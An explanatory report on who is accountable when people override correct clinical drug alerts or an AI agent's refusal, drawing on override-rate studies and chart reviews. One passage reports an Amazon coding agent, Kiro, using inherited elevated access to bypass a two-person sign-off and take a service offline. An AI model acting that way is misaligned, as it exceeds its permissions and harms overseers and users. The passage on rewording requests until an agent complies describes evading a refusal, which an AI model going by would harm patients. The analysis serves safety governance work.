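# Accountability when people override an AI system's correct refusal

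## Warnings, refusals and overrides: the basic terms

Software can warn a person against an action. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on a person's behalf as well as giving advice, can also refuse to carry the action out. An override happens when the person goes ahead anyway. Accountability for overrides becomes a problem when the warning or refusal was correct and someone is harmed. Hospitals already face this problem with prescribing software, which warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites earlier work in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96% of such warnings.

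### A refused prescription

Some clinics already use agents to write up orders. Oracle (2026) sells one that listens to the appointment and drafts orders, including prescriptions, for the doctor to review and approve. Suppose a doctor asks such an agent for co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Co-trimoxazole can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause serious bleeding. The agent declines to draft the order, names the interaction and offers a different antibiotic. The doctor, who is running late, opens the ordering screen and types the prescription in by hand. The ordering software runs its own interaction check and shows the same warning. The doctor picks "will monitor" from a list and signs. Nobody arranges the blood test needed to monitor the patient, who is in hospital with a bleed five days later.

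The agent's decision not to carry out the request is a *refusal*. The box is an *alert*, a message from software that an action the user is about to take may be harmful. The doctor *overrode* both by going ahead anyway. "Will monitor" is an *override reason*. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) note in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* that some systems ask for a reason and others do not. Those that ask may offer a fixed list, a free-text field or both. The bleed is an *adverse drug event*, an injury caused by a medicine or by an error in its use.

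The box was also a *soft stop*, a block that the user can pass, sometimes only after giving a reason. A *hard stop* would have blocked the order permanently or until someone else approved it. Published definitions of "hard stop" vary, which matters when comparing studies. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reserves the term for blocks that can't be passed or that require a substantial step, such as calling a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on. By that definition, the box was a hard stop, even though the doctor passed it with a single click on "will monitor".

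Refusals are harder to define than alerts. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of chatbots in mental health support, defines a refusal as any case in which a model fails, openly or implicitly, to engage with a request in the way people would expect from the context. This includes answers that redirect the conversation. By this definition, an agent that drafted the other antibiotic without saying so would have refused, and a hurried doctor might sign without noticing. But the definition also covers plain incompetence, so the narrower sense, a decision not to carry out the request, is more useful for working out who should be accountable for what.

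### When a refusal counts as correct

The machine can be right or wrong, and the person can go along with it or not, which gives four outcomes. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, sorted 382 drug alerts from a Seoul emergency department this way. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged from the medical records whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor responded well.

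| | Person complies | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert or refusal right** | Danger avoided (13 alerts) | Inappropriate override (15) |
| **Alert or refusal wrong** | Needless change or delay (8) | Justified override (340) |

The panel could not judge the doctor's response to the remaining 6 alerts, because the software had not collected reasons.

Doctors in this sample overrode 15 of the 28 correct alerts, but 340 of their 355 overrides were still justified because only 7.3% of all the alerts were correct (their *positive predictive value*). The figures are better for illustrating the table than for describing hospitals in general, because Park and colleagues deliberately picked 20 alerts that doctors often overrode. The reviewers agreed only modestly about the doctors' responses, with a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

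A case's row depends on the information available at the time, not what happened later. Suppose the antibiotic would cause a bleed in 5 of every 100 patients like this one, and the alternative works just as well. The refusal is then correct in all 100 cases. If a doctor overrides it every time, 95 patients will still come to no harm, and anyone scoring by outcome would mark the refusal wrong 95 times. Scoring by outcome can also make a baseless refusal look correct, if the patient then bleeds from an unrelated ulcer.

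Whose information counts is harder to settle. A patient may have stopped taking warfarin last week and told the doctor, while the chart still lists it. The refusal was reasonable given the chart, and the doctor was right to override it. It is sensible to judge the refusal by what the doctor and the agent knew between them, which makes it wrong without making the agent defective. Expert panels can only approximate that. In the studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewers set criteria for each type of alert, then checked the doctor's stated reason against the chart and the guidelines. If nobody recorded in the chart or the reason field that the patient had stopped taking warfarin, a panel could well mark a good override as bad.

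### How a refusal differs from an alert

When a doctor overrides an alert, the doctor's own order goes through, but after a refusal there is no order and somebody has to produce one. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes five levels of clinical AI: informational support, advice, human-confirmed execution, bounded delegated action and adaptive autonomous management. An important change comes at the third level, where the software prepares executable orders that a person must authorise case by case. Another comes at the fourth, where it may act without that authorisation. Drug alerts belong to the second level, advice, while a refusal to act is possible only if the software could otherwise have done at least part of the job.

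How much a refusal obstructs care depends on the system's level of autonomy. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes supervised agents that may only draft and queue orders for a clinician to sign. If one of these refuses, the doctor has to spend a minute typing the order. If an agent with delegated authority refuses, the action itself isn't carried out, and there may be no clinician watching.

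A person who still wants the task done can command the agent to do it anyway, if the agent accepts such commands. One log then records the refusal, the command and the action. Doing the task by hand splits the record between the agent's log, which ends at the refusal, and the hospital's system, which holds a signed order with nothing linking it to the agent. Using another tool splits the record further, perhaps between two companies that never compare logs. Rewording the request until the same agent complies may be the worst case for an investigator, because the log then looks as if the user accepted the refusal and asked for something else.

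Such gaps can hide overrides even within one hospital system. In Park and colleagues' sample, the log listed 182 alerts as heeded because the doctor had changed or dropped the order. The team reclassified an alert as overridden if the same patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours. Their totals imply that at least 155 of the 182 were overrides. Manual entry after a refusal follows the same pattern, and finding it also requires matching patient, drug and time across records.

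Public records of AI accidents contain even less detail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from the two main public repositories, neither of which records whether the agent had a checkpoint where a person could step in, or how many actions separated the last human input from the harm. Bypassed refusals would be about as hard to find there.

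The way developers build a refusal also affects what a reviewer can reconstruct. *Aletheia*, a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, uses ordinary code to screen the clinician's text before any of it reaches the language model, and refuses requests about drug doses. *Aletheia* (2026) reports that the screen handled all 21 test inputs correctly, refusing 9 and passing 12. The test is tiny, but a reviewer can run the same text through the same code and get the same answer. A reviewer can't count on that when a refusal depends on a model following its instructions. However, a screen that looks for words about dosing is crude, because it cannot distinguish a dangerous prescription from a safe one.

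### Which refusals a person may override

Some refusals should yield to a person who insists, and others should not. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a short position paper on robots and software agents, try to draw the line. They start with a life-cycle for any command that a machine might refuse:

1. The machine checks whether the task is feasible. It may find out only by trying and failing.
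2. It checks whether the task is safe, then whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, then whether it would disrupt more important work.
3. It accepts the command, or refuses and gives its grounds.
4. The person may respond with an override, which sends the machine back to deliberate again.

Checking every command would be slow, so the paper sketches ways to decide when to run the checks: a fixed list of suspect commands, a threshold that triggers the checks, or patterns the machine learned from examining a random sample. Whether a person may override a refusal depends on why the machine refused. The cases below come from the paper.

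| Ground for refusal | Can the user override it? | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | The robot's battery is empty |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | A surgeon wants a risky approach |
| Unsafe for the environment | No | An industrial robot has workers nearby |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency | A passenger tells a robot taxi to go off-road |
| Unethical | Yes | A user wants phishing emails sent |
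| Antisocial | Yes | (none given) |
| Illegal | Yes | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | Another robot is due to clean the spill |

The machine and the user communicate through two channels. The machine uses the first to justify its refusal. It gives a trace of what it tried if the task is infeasible, a safety analysis if the task is unsafe, the norm and the reason behind it if the task violates one, and its ranking of duties if other duties take priority. The user uses the second to supply proof of authority and agree to assume liability. Where the table allows an override, those two steps are enough to override a refusal based on safety or efficiency. Overriding a refusal based on norms also requires a structured dialogue, and the paper leaves the rules for ending that dialogue to later work.

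The warfarin prescription does not fit the table because the person at risk is the patient, who is neither the user nor part of "the environment" in any ordinary sense. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss their surgeon under the user's safety, on the grounds that people may accept risks to themselves, but in surgery the patient bears the risk. They protect nearby workers because the workers cannot consent to the operator's risk. Applied strictly, that reasoning would protect patients too, and no doctor could ever override a clinical refusal. This would cause serious harm, given 340 justified overrides among 382 alerts in Seoul. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions a nearly hard stop that led to clinically important delays in treatment. The scheme needs a separate row for people in the user's care, who may have agreed to the risk themselves.

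The row on the user's own safety has a different problem. It conflicts with the paper's discussion of a robot guide dog that refuses to cross on a green light because a car is running the red. The table would let the blind owner override the refusal, but the discussion gives the owner no right to do so. The natural fix is to make the right to override depend on whether the user understands the danger, and the owner may not understand it without seeing the car. Slavkovik and colleagues already require such understanding before a user may order a breach of a norm.

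The paper also holds that a person may order a machine to break the law if they understand the breach and accept liability, because it treats machines as tools that extend a person's will. This is plausible for a passenger who needs an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital, but much less so for the phishing emails, whose victims have agreed to nothing. According to the table, a user can insist on those emails at any time but can make a robot clean a spill out of turn only in an emergency. In another example, the passenger wants the U-turn because there are no cameras or police nearby. Accepting liability means little if the person expects not to get caught, unless the machine keeps the evidence.

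Most writing on AI agents and law holds that agents should refuse to break the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that lawless agents could gravely endanger life, liberty and the rule of law. They propose, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates it, that agents should reject illegal actions even when these serve the people they work for. The argument borrows from the law on human agents, who keep their own duty to obey the law so that an employer cannot profit by pushing harm onto others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise limits an agent's loyalty to what the law allows. Developers have set similar limits. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, put most prohibitions on breaking the law and on direct physical harm at a level that neither users nor developers could override.

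The case for a flat ban on overriding refusals based on illegality is strong where the crime has victims. It is weaker for the emergency drive to hospital, and a machine can also misread the law. A narrower version of the Slavkovik rule would withstand both objections. It would let a person override such a refusal in a real emergency, or when the risk falls on that person alone.

Proof of authority can also fail. Wang and colleagues describe Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems, which was formally a hard stop. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

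### Three senses of accountability

People who call for accountability after an override may want someone to explain the decision, face discipline, or pay compensation. The doctor in the warfarin case might have to explain the decision to the patient or to a hospital safety committee. An explanation implies no fault, so doctors could give one for every justified override. Discipline is a penalty for the individual, such as a reprimand or the loss of a licence, and a hospital can discipline a doctor for a reckless override even if it hurt nobody. Payment compensates the patient and may come from the hospital or an insurer. A hospital can pay even when the mistake deserves no punishment.

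An AI agent can contribute only to the explanation, by recording its reasons. Discipline and payment fall on people and organisations, because an agent has no money or career. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI "henchmen" cannot be meaningfully punished, whereas fear of prosecution restrains human subordinates.

To override a safety refusal through Slavkovik and colleagues' user channel, a user must accept liability but need not explain why. Accepting liability is a promise to pay, though whether it binds anyone is a legal question. A doctor could meet this requirement and still leave reviewers no basis for judging whether the override was right.

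Others besides the doctor may also be accountable. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly allocate accountability when AI-supported action contributes to a patient's harm. Wang and colleagues assign part of the responsibility to whoever configured the system, usually the *deployer* (the organisation that puts it to use). In the warfarin case, the hospital chose a soft stop for a dangerous interaction and let a doctor click "will monitor" without ordering the test.

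## Alert logs: how often clinicians override

Doctors override most drug alerts, as the doctor who clicked "will monitor" did. Hospitals know this because their ordering software logs each alert and what happened to the order. The *override rate* is the share of alerts after which the person goes ahead with the order unchanged.

### How software raises an alert and logs the response

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes a common arrangement at two teaching hospitals in Riyadh. When a doctor enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's current and past medicines and a set of rules. The vendor supplied some of the rules, and the hospitals' pharmacists adapted others. If a rule matches, an alert appears, and the doctor can cancel the order, change it or override the alert.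 The log records the type of alert, the response and any reason the doctor gave.

The software applies its rules literally. A doctor who wants a 9 mg dose of warfarin has to combine tablets of different strengths, which may trigger several duplicate-drug alerts.

At Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, an alert appears as a line of text under the order while the doctor is still typing, and the doctor can carry on without responding. That leaves no click to log, so Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, wrote rules to infer overrides from the final order. An interaction alert counts as overridden if the doctor ordered both drugs anyway, and a dose alert counts if the dose stayed the same. When two clinicians checked a sample against the records, the rules were right 95% of the time. But the rules cannot distinguish a doctor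 who read the warning and disagreed from one who never noticed it, which matters if the patient is harmed and someone asks the doctor to explain.

### Rates across studies

The newest pooled estimate is from *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). This review of 44 studies of drug interaction alerts found an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval: 73.0 to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 articles, found a rate of 90% (interval: 85 to 95%). In that meta-analysis, rates were high even after hospitals had adjusted their software to show far fewer alerts.

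A hospital can't use either average to predict its own override rate, because rates vary so much between studies. In the 2024 analysis, I², the estimated share of variation between studies that goes beyond chance, was 100%. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) lists 34 studies with rates from 55 to 98% and does not calculate an average. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports rates from 46.2 to 96.2% across 23 studies of all kinds of drug alerts. The range can be even wider within a single type of alert, such as 2.1 to 87.1% for alerts about drugs that are risky in old age.

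Some of the spread in override rates comes from how overrides are counted. Villa Zapata and colleagues note that studies differ in how they define an override and display alerts, and that hospitals disagree about which interactions are serious. Two studies in their table each report exactly 24,849 alerts from two sites in Massachusetts over three years, so they presumably used the same log, but one reports an override rate of 60% and the other 55%.

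### Two logs side by side

The Riyadh and Seoul logs are both large, and they overlap in time.

| | Two hospitals, Riyadh | Emergency department, Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2015 to December 2017 | July 2016 to December 2017 |
| Drug orders | 5,114,310 | 748,339 |
| Alerts | 4,446,730 | 102,887 |
| Alerts per 100 orders | 87 | 14 |
| Override rate, all alerts | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| Drug interaction | 97.3% | 66.2% |
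| Dose | 97.8% | 65.3% |
| Duplicate drug | 94.7% | 64.4% |
| Drug allergy | 91.3% | 51.9% |

Duplicate-drug alerts don't explain the gap, although they made up almost 80% of the alerts in Riyadh and only about 1% in Seoul. Without them, the Riyadh rate rises slightly, to 96.9%, and Riyadh's doctors overrode far more alerts of every type in the table.

Alert volume is a better candidate for explaining why Riyadh's override rate was higher than Seoul's, though Riyadh's outpatient figures count against it. The software there raised 323 alerts per 100 inpatient orders and only 38 or 39 per 100 outpatient orders in the same hospitals, yet outpatient doctors overrode a larger share of their alerts (97.8%, against 93.6% for inpatients). Yoo and colleagues credit Seoul's lower rate partly to the design, which shows the warning while the doctor can still easily change the order, but they had no comparison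 group to test this.

The Seoul figure is also probably too low, because it misses the repeat prescriptions that Park and colleagues found in the same department. If doctors had really overridden the same share of apparently heeded alerts in the earlier log as in Park and colleagues' study, the override rate would be about 95%, almost the same as Riyadh's. This is a rough upper estimate, because Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had changed its drug database in the meantime. Still, much of the difference between the two cities could come from how researchers count overrides.

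### What predicts an override

The strongest predictor of an override is having overridden the same alert before. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. The chance of overriding a later repeat was 99.9% if the clinician had overridden the first alert and 58.4% if the clinician had accepted it.

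A patient's history with a drug has a similar effect. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrowly targeted alert that warns about common painkillers when a patient's genes slow their breakdown. Clinicians overrode it only 37% of the time. The paper's counts imply a rate of 60% for patients who had taken such painkillers before and 4% for those who had not. Overriding more often for prior users may be sensible, since having tolerated a drug before is some evidence that a patient can tolerate it again.

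In Seoul, residents overrode 64.2% of alerts and faculty overrode 55.9%. The gap remained after Yoo and colleagues adjusted for the patients and the types of alert. They had expected faculty to override more, because they thought experienced doctors would already know the information in the alerts. The override rate fell as cases became more urgent, from 68.6% for the least urgent to 57.1% for the most urgent. Doctors overrode 86.4% of alerts for patients with cuts, compared with 49.4% for patients with nausea or vomiting.

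Acceptance may also depend on profession. The nurse practitioners in New York were about four and a half times as likely as the doctors to accept a drug alert, after adjustment for how ill their patients were and how many alerts were repeats. They still accepted only 0.9% of their alerts.

These patterns make the override rate a poor way to judge individuals. A resident who spends the night stitching cuts will look more reckless than a professor who sees the sickest patients, and no one can tell from the log alone whether either made a bad decision.

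### Evidence for alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is *alert fatigue*, a decline in people's response to alerts after they have seen many of little value. This is plausible, but researchers have assumed it more often than they have measured it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition. That review used the number of alerts, which is a supposed cause of fatigue rather than a measure of it. Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, and only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

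Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue were the main cause, clinicians would override every type of alert at a similar rate. In the Riyadh log, doctors overrode 95 to 98% of duplicate, dose and interaction alerts, which looks like indiscriminate clicking. But they overrode only 64.2% of egg-allergy alerts and 49.3% of a rare type labelled "new drug allergy", so they must have been reading some of the alerts.

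Ray and colleagues' proposed definition is a sustained fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. They present it as a hypothesis to test. Several studies have tracked responses in ways that nearly fit this definition.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue: overload, in which clinicians have too much information to pick out the useful alerts, and desensitisation, in which they stop responding to an alert as it becomes familiar. Their clearest results concern reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% fall in the likelihood of accepting one, and each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% fall. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Clinicians also did not steadily lose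 interest in new reminders. Of the six that the researchers could follow, only a flu-vaccine reminder showed an early peak and a decline, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. The effects were harder to test for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall.

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence that fatigue builds up. It tracked a single depression alert across 55,649 visits to 418 doctors at UCLA Health in California. Doctors who had seen more than 720 non-drug alerts in the previous 90 days had 0.38 times the odds of responding, compared with those who had seen fewer than 125. The estimates barely changed when the model controlled for fixed differences between doctors, which makes it less likely that the result arose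 simply because doctors who ignore alerts anyway also receive more of them. The decline in responses was gradual, followed a doubling in the number of competing alerts per visit, and began before the pandemic and a big software upgrade.

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2.7 million drug alerts from across a Seoul hospital. Overrides started to rise about a year into the log, with no major change to the software. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts.

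There is good evidence that people respond less when they receive more alerts, but none of these studies checked whether the ignored alerts were correct. Doctors may respond less because they are tired, or because they have learned which alerts are useless. Newton et al. (2026) recommend that researchers ask clinicians about their own experience of fatigue as well as measuring it objectively, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

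### What an override rate can show

Clinicians can have a high override rate without being fatigued if most alerts are wrong. Suppose doctors place 10,000 orders, of which 200 are dangerous. The software flags 180 of the dangerous orders and 980 of the 9,800 safe ones, so it classifies 90% of each group correctly. But because safe orders are so much more common, only 180 of the 1,160 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 15.5%.

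A clinician who made no mistakes would override the 980 false alerts and heed the rest, for an override rate of 84.5%. A clinician who overrode 90% of the 1,160 alerts would override 1,044. Only 980 are false, so at least 64 dangerous orders would go through.

Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be "probability matching", which means responding to alerts about as often as they turn out to be right. A clinician who did this blindly would heed a random 15.5% of alerts and have the same override rate as one who heeded all the correct alerts and no others.

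| Clinician | Override rate | Flagged dangerous orders let through |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 84.5% | 0 of 180 |
| Heeds 15.5% of alerts at random | 84.5% | about 152 of 180 |
| Overrides 90%, best case | 90% | 64 of 180 |
| Overrides 90%, worst case | 90% | 180 of 180 |

If *r* is the override rate and *p* is the positive predictive value, wrong overrides make up at least *r* + *p* − 1 of all alerts, whenever that sum is above zero. The actual share can be much higher. In the sample that Park and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 355 of 382 alerts and 28 of the alerts were correct, so the minimum was one wrong override, but the reviewers found 15.

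A good clinician overrides a larger share of alerts when dangerous orders are rarer. If only 20 of the 10,000 orders were dangerous and the software were just as accurate, a perfect clinician would override 98.2% of alerts. Riyadh's 95.2% override rate therefore doesn't prove that its doctors were careless. But the alerts there seldom changed an order, which is a reason to examine both the alerts and the doctors' decisions. The override rate also leaves out the dangerous orders that the software never flagged (20 of the 200 in the original example).

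Villa Zapata and colleagues ask whether hospitals should use the override rate as a measure of quality. They suggest counting the alerts that staff can link to a reported injury, though they concede this would mean searching medical records and working out whether the interaction caused the harm.

### Override rates for AI refusals

None of these studies involved an AI agent that refused a request, but the same arithmetic would apply. If nearly all the requests an agent receives are safe, it could judge 90% of requests correctly and still be wrong in most of its refusals. Users would then be right to override most of its refusals.

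Users would probably behave differently with an agent, because getting round a refusal takes more work than clicking past an alert. Suppose the agent refuses the same 1,160 orders, and its users give up on all 180 dangerous ones and half of the 980 safe ones. The override rate is now 42%, compared with the perfect clinician's 84.5%, but 490 patients have gone without a drug their doctor was right to order, or have had to wait for it. A developer therefore shouldn't advertise a low override rate as proof that its agent refuses well.

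Deployers would also have to decide what to count. If an agent refuses the same repeat prescription every month and the New York pattern holds, one doctor's decision will appear in the log as a dozen overrides a year. It would be better to count each decision once.

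## Chart reviews: which overrides were wrong and what harm followed

To find out which overrides were wrong, researchers have to read patients' records. Most chart reviews follow the same steps:

1. The researchers draw a sample of overridden alerts from the log.
2. They write criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines and their own clinical experience.
3. Two reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, apply the criteria separately, and a third person settles disagreements.
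4. In a few studies, reviewers then search the record for an injury that the drug could have caused.

Reviewers usually agree with each other. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports kappas between 0.79 and 0.97, though Park and colleagues' panel in Seoul reached only 0.28. A high kappa means only that two people applied the criteria the same way. The criteria can still be wrong, and different criteria can lead to very different verdicts on similar decisions.

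### Broken promises in primary care

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had already cut back their alert rules to reduce false alarms. Clinicians still overrode 60% of the alerts and had to choose a reason each time. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, for a total of 496.

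A physician and a pharmacist judged an override inappropriate if the drug pair carried a serious risk, such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure. By this standard, 338 overrides (68.2%) were appropriate and 158 were not. The team then read the records of the 338 and found that the clinicians had done what they said they would in only 214 cases. If an override is appropriate only when the clinician follows through, 43% of the 496 were appropriate.

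Monitoring was the action clinicians most often promised and most often failed to carry out. They did it in 43 (35.5%) of the 121 appropriate overrides in which they chose "will monitor as recommended".

The doctor in the warfarin case would probably have passed the first step of this review. Fourteen of the 496 overrides combined warfarin or a similar drug with an antibiotic from the family that includes co-trimoxazole. The panel marked only one override in the whole sample as inappropriate because of bleeding, so it probably passed at least 13 of the 14. The doctor would have failed the second step by never ordering the blood test. That step was lenient too, because a test ordered within three weeks counted as monitoring, and the doctor's patient bled after five days.

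An override can also be justified even if the clinician explains it poorly. In 80 cases clinicians chose "other" as their reason and typed nothing, but the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them.

The team sampled only the heaviest overriders, so the 32% rate of inappropriate overrides is not an estimate for all the practices. The reviewers' criteria may matter even more. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists another outpatient review, by some of the same researchers, that appears to use the same log. Its reviewers judged only 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 68.2% in the study by Slight and colleagues. A doctor facing discipline over an override would want to know which criteria the panel planned to use.

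### Appropriateness by type of alert

Whether an override is appropriate depends largely on the type of alert, according to *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of evidence on patient safety. Two studies of intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston illustrate this. The first, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* by Wong, Amato and colleagues, reviewed alerts from software the hospital had built itself. The second reviewed 2,448 overrides from six units after the hospital switched to a commercial system in May 2015. Reviewers judged 81.6% of those overrides appropriate overall.

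| Type of alert | Appropriate, old software | Appropriate, new software | Overrides reviewed, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 94% | 83.4% | 277 |
| Drug interaction | 84% | 82.0% | 1,806 |
| Dose | not studied | 43.9% | 41 |
| Risky in old age | 57% | 14.3% | 21 |
| Kidney function | 27% | 87.5% | 303 |

The figures for kidney alerts more than tripled after the alerts changed, so the rise doesn't show that doctors became more careful. The hospital had tailored its old kidney alerts closely to each patient, so a doctor who overrode one was usually wrong. The commercial software added alerts about electrolytes such as potassium. These alerts had little clinical value and accounted for half of the kidney overrides, and doctors were right to dismiss most of them.

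Doctors overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about old age, but 18 of the 21 overrides in the sample were wrong. When alerts are good, doctors follow most of them, and most of the few overrides are wrong. A hospital that improves its alerts should therefore expect a larger share of overrides to be wrong, even as the number of wrong overrides falls.

The dose figure comes from a small sample, mostly of sedatives. In *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) reviewed 1,418 overrides of high-dose alerts in the same kinds of unit at the same hospital and judged 88.8% appropriate. Many of the alerts contradicted the hospital's own dosing guidelines. Doctors overrode 429 alerts about continuous infusions, and the reviewers agreed with all but three of those decisions.

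Hospitals also differ in which types of alerts are overridden inappropriately. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study of inpatients in which nearly all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, while most overrides of kidney and age alerts were not. But in Riyadh, Alsaidan and colleagues found that allergy alerts were the type that doctors most often overrode inappropriately.

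### Opposite verdicts in Leuven and Taipei

At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, a doctor who wants to override an alert about a "very severe" interaction must type a reason and confirm it with a password. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors still overrode 88.2% of these alerts. Pharmacists then reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change in 453 (3.2%). Doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations.

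The software caused much of this mismatch. It searched for interacting drugs within seven days on either side of a new prescription, so it raised an alert even when one drug was replacing the other. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides involving two blood thinners and found 88 in which the patient was on both. The doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88 cases. These reviews took place during treatment, so the pharmacists could prevent harm as well as count mistakes. However, a pharmacist's decision not to intervene does not necessarily mean they thought the override was right.

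MedGuard is a system that warns doctors when a drug does not suit a patient's diagnosis. In *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, Poly, Islam and Li report that doctors at a teaching hospital in Taipei overrode 38.7% of 1,409 alerts in January 2021. Two pharmacists reviewed 500 of the 545 overrides and judged only 11 (2.2%) appropriate.

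This result is hard to trust. Both reviewers had ties to AESOP, the company behind MedGuard, and they wrote the criteria themselves. The examples are also unconvincing. One overridden alert concerned amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure and angina, in a woman whose recorded diagnosis was an irregular heartbeat. She may have had high blood pressure that nobody recorded at that visit. Another alert concerned alprazolam, an anxiety drug, in a patient with pneumonia and asthma, though sedatives can be risky for patients with lung disease.

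The low override rate is misleading too, because MedGuard lets doctors "accept" an alert without changing the drug. The paper's figures for each department add up to 571 such alerts and only 72 that led to a change. If those 571 are counted as overrides, the override rate rises from 38.7% to 79%.

### Injuries after overrides

The Boston study of the commercial software ran from July 2016 to April 2017 and produced the most striking figures on harm. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. In each of these cases, one researcher summarised the record, and two others decided whether the patient had suffered an adverse drug event. Those two did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate.

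They found 56 definite or potential events. The published rates are 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high when the override was inappropriate.

Suppose doctors override 1,000 alerts, 800 of them appropriately. At the published rates, the 200 inappropriate overrides lead to 33 events and the 800 appropriate ones lead to 22. The inappropriate overrides are a fifth of the total but account for 60% of the 55 events. A hospital that disciplined doctors only when a patient was hurt would still miss 167 of the 200 inappropriate overrides, and 40% of the overrides it punished would be appropriate ones.

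The example overstates the number of injuries. The study found 56 events after 2,448 overrides, or 23 per 1,000 rather than 55. The rates differ partly because researchers looked for harm only when the patient had received the drug. Another reason is that the published rates appear to be unweighted averages across the five types of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* lists a rate for each type, and their averages match the headline figures exactly. If the rates were averaged this way, the 21 overrides of age alerts counted as much as the 1,806 overrides of interaction alerts.

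The odds ratio is also less certain than its published 95% confidence interval of 4.63 to 7.71 suggests. With only 56 events, a standard calculation gives an interval at least as wide as 3.6 to 10.4, regardless of how the events are split between the two groups. Inappropriate overrides still look more dangerous, but "six times" is only a rough estimate.

The evidence from high-dose alerts is weaker still. Wong and colleagues report 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, based on one event among 20 patients' orders and ten among 791. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but Fisher's exact test, the method it names, gives about 0.24 on these counts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

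The 20 and the 791 count only the orders that led to a patient receiving the drug. The reviewers judged 159 overrides inappropriate, so in 139 of those cases the patient never received it. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other doctors may have caught the errors. Counting every override, whether or not the patient received the drug, gives 0.6 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 0.8 per 100 appropriate ones. The later checks may have removed the extra danger altogether, but only one event followed an inappropriate override, which is too little evidence to be sure.

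### Whether the overrides caused the injuries

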